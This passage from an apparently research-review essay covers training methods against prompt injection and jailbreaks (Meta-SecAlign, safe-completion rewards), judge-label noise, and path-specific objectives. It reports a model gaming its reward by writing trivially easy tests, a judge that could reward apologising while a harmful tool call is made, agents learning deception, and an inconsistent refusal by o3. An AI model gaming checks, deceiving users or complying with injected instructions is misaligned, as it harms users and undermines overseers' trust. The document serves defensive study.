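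In one training example, the user asks for a recipe for a named dish, and the data is the word "Omelette". The researchers add a question about the origins of yoga to the data. The preferred answer is what the original model writes without the added question, and the rejected answer is what it writes when asked only about yoga. They trained on 19,157 such examples with direct preference optimization, which minimises

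$$\log\left(1 + \left(\frac{\rho_{\text{rejected}}}{\rho_{\text{preferred}}}\right)^{\beta}\right)$$

Here ρ is the probability of an answer under the model in training, divided by its probability under the original model, with the injection present in both cases. The exponent β is a positive constant. The loss falls as the model shifts probability from the rejected answer to the preferred one.

The preferred answer is close to the counterfactual output T(0), the output without the malicious instruction. If training succeeded completely, T(1), the output with the instruction, would equal T(0), and the instruction would cause no harm through the assistant, whether by compliance or by a leaking refusal. Chen and colleagues therefore don't need to define compliance. But the preferred answers never mention the injection, so training on them doesn't teach the model to warn the user about an attack.

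The results for Llama-3.3-70B were as follows. SecAlign is an earlier version of the method.

| | Original model | SecAlign | Meta-SecAlign |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo: user's tasks completed | 59.8% | 6.2% | 84.5% |
| AgentDojo: attacks that succeeded | 14.7% | 0% | 1.9% |
| WASP: user's tasks completed | 62.2% | 45.9% | 59.5% |
| WASP: agent diverted | 20.2% | 4.8% | 1.2% |
| WASP: attacker's goal reached | 2.4% | 1.2% | 0% |
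| Adaptive attacks that succeeded | 98.1% | 53.8% | 47.1% |

SecAlign stopped every AgentDojo attack, but the model also did little of what users asked. Its training examples nearly always had the injection at the end, so the model learned to ignore the last instruction, which was often the user's own request. Meta-SecAlign puts about half of the injections at the start. This change raised the share of AgentDojo tasks completed from 15.5% to 84.5%, with the rest of the new method unchanged. Meta-SecAlign also completed more tasks than the original Llama model, but that gain seems specific to this model. On three other models, Meta-SecAlign lowered task completion by one to two points.

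The injected questions contain no harmful requests, yet the training carried over to attacks on agents that use tools. A trainer who targets compliance therefore needs no examples of real damage. The trainer can also penalize more failures. Of the 17 WASP runs in which an attack diverted the original model, a penalty for finished attacks would apply to only two, while a penalty for diversion would apply to all of them.

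Adaptive attacks still succeeded against the method in nearly half of 208 cases. The attacker had full access to the model and searched for text that would make it begin its answer with the word "Hacked". The success rate measures only compliance, since printing the word harms nobody.

### Penalising harm by severity

For jailbreaks, the traditional way to penalise compliance is refusal training, which rewards a model for refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. Whether the model refuses can then depend heavily on how a request is worded. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) gives an example from OpenAI's o3, which was trained this way. The model answered a technical question about igniting fireworks material from a distance but refused a more suspicious-sounding request for the same information.

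OpenAI's alternative, safe-completion training, judges the answer instead of the request. The model first learns from examples to choose between a full answer, a high-level answer without operational detail, and a refusal that offers alternatives. It then learns by reinforcement, with the reward

$$r = h \times s$$

Safety, s, is 1 for an answer that follows the content policy and 0 for a severe violation, with values in between for milder ones. For illicit requests, the policy's test is whether the answer would make harmful action materially easier. Helpfulness, h, also runs from 0 to 1 and counts useful alternatives as well as direct answers.

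Because the reward is helpfulness (h) multiplied by safety (s), a more helpful answer can score higher despite a mild policy violation. Suppose a safe redirection has h = 0.6 and s = 1, for a reward of 0.6. A fuller answer that breaks the policy and has h = 0.9 gets 0.45 if s = 0.5, but 0.72 if s = 0.8. Training would therefore favour the fuller answer when s = 0.8.

Yuan and colleagues used about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT users to compare two versions of a model similar to o4-mini that differed only in their safety training. The safe-completion version was safer than the other on dual-use prompts, which could serve either a legitimate or a harmful purpose, and about as safe on benign and malicious ones. It did slightly worse on malicious requests about illicit activity, though the researchers think the additional failures were probably mild. One would expect such failures from a reward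 that tolerates some mild violations.

Human reviewers, who did not see OpenAI's policy, compared the two versions on 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour. They rated 90% of the safe-completion version's answers safe and 87% of the refusal-trained version's. The share they rated clearly unsafe was a third lower for the safe-completion version. This is good evidence that safe-completion training as a whole works better than refusal training, but it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from grading severity, because the training examples and the reward for helpfulness changed too.

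The differences were larger between o3 and GPT-5 Thinking, which had safe-completion training. GPT-5 Thinking was safer by 9 percentage points on dual-use prompts and 10 on malicious ones. On 620 prompts about biological risks, 14.7% of its unsafe answers could have caused moderate or high harm, compared with 42.7% for o3. But the two models also differ in architecture, training data and general ability. In the controlled comparison on the same biological prompts, the two versions were equally safe, and the safe-completion version was more helpful.

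Measuring severity as a share of unsafe answers can also mislead. If a model made the same serious mistakes as before and added some mild ones, the serious share would fall even though the model had not improved. Yuan and colleagues therefore also report severity as a share of all answers on the main set of prompts. Safe-completion training again reduced the more severe categories on this measure.

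A later benchmark, *OpenSafeIntent* (Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues, 2026), suggests that the high-level answers are a weak point. It tested 20 models from several developers on benign, dual-use and malicious versions of 115 tasks. On the dual-use versions, 58.1% of high-level answers were unsafe, versus 52.1% of direct answers. Leaving out the steps did not help much, because an overview can still reveal a vulnerability or a useful strategy. Only 18.7% of answers were unsafe when the model turned the request into a safer task and gave concrete help with that.

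GPT-5.4 scored highest for combined safety and helpfulness, but only 0.56 out of 1. Uppaal and colleagues then asked each model what kind of answer would be appropriate for the dual-use prompts it had answered unsafely. GPT-5.4 often chose a limited answer or a refusal, so it could recognise the risk but had failed to act on it. The benchmark doesn't include a refusal-trained version of GPT-5.4, so it cannot show whether safe-completion training made these failures more or less common.

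In all these tests, graders rated harm from the text alone, without checking whether a dangerous answer was correct or whether anyone could have used it.

### Using both labels

A trainer with separate labels for compliance and loss could combine them in one reward:

$$R = -aM - bL$$

L is the loss in a run, and a and b are weights that the trainer chooses. In the reward table, a is 3 and b is 1. If L₁ is the loss when the assistant complies in a given run and L₀ the loss when it does not, complying lowers the reward by

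$$a + b(L_1 - L_0)$$

The second term is the effect of compliance on loss, multiplied by b. A reward on harm therefore already accounts for how much damage compliance does at the model's current skill, and the trainer doesn't need mediation analysis to calculate it. The first term allows for damage that would not show up in training, for example because a future version will be more competent or have access to more dangerous tools.

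Separate weights for the two steps are only a proposal so far. Chen and colleagues trained on compliance, Yuan and colleagues trained on the graded output, and neither team compared the two targets on the same model. Compliance itself may need more than one label, because training models to refuse in words reduced harmful tool calls cleanly in only three of the seven models that Nawal and colleagues tested. They propose comparing training on refusals, on tool calls and on both, with the same training budget for each.

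Errors in the labels change the weights. Suppose a judge gives yes-or-no labels and its mistakes are random. The average difference between its labels for true cases and for false ones is

$$J = \text{TPR} - \text{FPR}$$

TPR and FPR are again the shares of true and false cases that the judge flags. A perfect judge has a J of 1, and one that guesses has a J of 0. Suppose a and b are both 1, harm is a yes-or-no outcome, and complying raises its probability by 55 percentage points, as in the inbox example. With perfect labels, complying adds an expected penalty of 1 for the attempt and 0.55 for the harm. If J is 0.9 for compliance and 0.5 for harm, these penalties drop to 0.9 and about 0.28, so harm's share of the total falls from 35% to 23%. A trainer who knew both values of J could correct for this by raising b.

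*Rate or Fate?* (2026) analyses how such noise affects reinforcement learning. When J is above 0, the model still learns the right behaviour, but more slowly. At 0 it learns nothing useful, and below 0 the wrong behaviour takes over. Experiments on programming tasks with artificial noise showed the same boundary at 0.

Systematic errors are more dangerous than random ones. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) explains that a model can learn to exploit an error that depends on a property of its answer, such as a keyword, but not an error that occurs at random. For instance, if a judge reads only the text and treats any apology as a refusal, training could reward a model for apologising while it makes the harmful tool call.

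Harm labels may be least reliable on the prompts where judging severity matters most. Uppaal and colleagues compared their automatic grader with people and found that it underrated severity by an average of 0.71 on a scale from 0 to 3 for dual-use prompts, but by only 0.08 for benign and malicious prompts. If a grader with this bias supplied the reward, training would penalise harmful answers to dual-use prompts too lightly, and increasing b for all prompts would not fix the imbalance.

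### Removing a path from the objective

Another approach uses mediation analysis in the training objective. In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) consider agents that can earn reward by changing something they should leave alone. For example, a recommender system might get more clicks by making its users' tastes more predictable. They call something "delicate" if it is easy to manipulate and hard to write a good reward for.

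Let a be an action, ā a default action, and Z the delicate part of the world. An ordinary agent maximises the average utility U(a, Z(a)). Under a path-specific objective, it maximises

$$E[U(a, Z(\bar a))]$$

The agent is rewarded for the utility its action would produce if the delicate part, Z, developed as it would under the default action. Subtracting the utility of the default action gives a natural direct effect, so the agent is trained only on the effects of its action that don't pass through Z.

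In the simplest example, an agent is trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way earns 1 point and the short way earns 10, but a person is blocking the short way, and the agent can push them into a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person and takes the short way. When the person's position is treated as the delicate part, the agent calculates its reward as if the person were still on the path, so pushing gains nothing and the agent takes the long way.

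Farquhar and colleagues also tested the objective on a simulated recommender system. The objective slowed the drift in users' interests but did not stop it, and there was no meaningful loss of accuracy. In the simulation, users become more interested in whatever they see, so even random recommendations change their interests. Removing the incentive to cause a harm makes an agent safe only if the harm rarely happens as a side effect.

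The idea is hard to apply to compliance. Users' tastes are a part of the world that the agent's action affects, whereas compliance is a feature of the action itself, so there is no arrow from action to compliance to remove. The recommender also earns reward by changing tastes, but an assistant that forwards a bank statement to a stranger may gain no reward from it. It may have learned to follow instructions too readily. Over more than one time step, no experiment can determine the path-specific effect without further assumptions, because of the "recanting witness" problem that Avin and colleagues identified. Farquhar and colleagues therefore calculate it in simulation.

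The user's beliefs might be a better candidate for the delicate part. If an assistant earns reward whenever the user approves a transfer, a path-specific objective could remove its incentive to mislead her, but it could also remove its incentive to inform her. *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (Sahbane, Ward and Åslund, 2023) found this problem in one of two simple games. Removing the agent's influence on the other player prevented deception in both games. In the second game, however, the agent could earn points only by giving the other player information, so the agent learned nothing. A method that checked each strategy and rejected only the deceptive ones found the best honest strategy in both games.

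Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) tested a related idea in *MONA* by training the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash to write tests for a program and then write the program. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write tests that were trivially easy to pass. MONA rewards each step only for its immediate result and for how useful an overseer expects it to be, so the model could no longer gain reward later by writing easy tests. Programs from the MONA-trained model scored lower on the model's own tests but higher on a separate, high-quality set.

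None of these experiments with altered objectives involved malicious instructions. MONA also cannot prevent a single bad action that earns a high reward by itself, and an assistant can forward a bank statement with one tool call.
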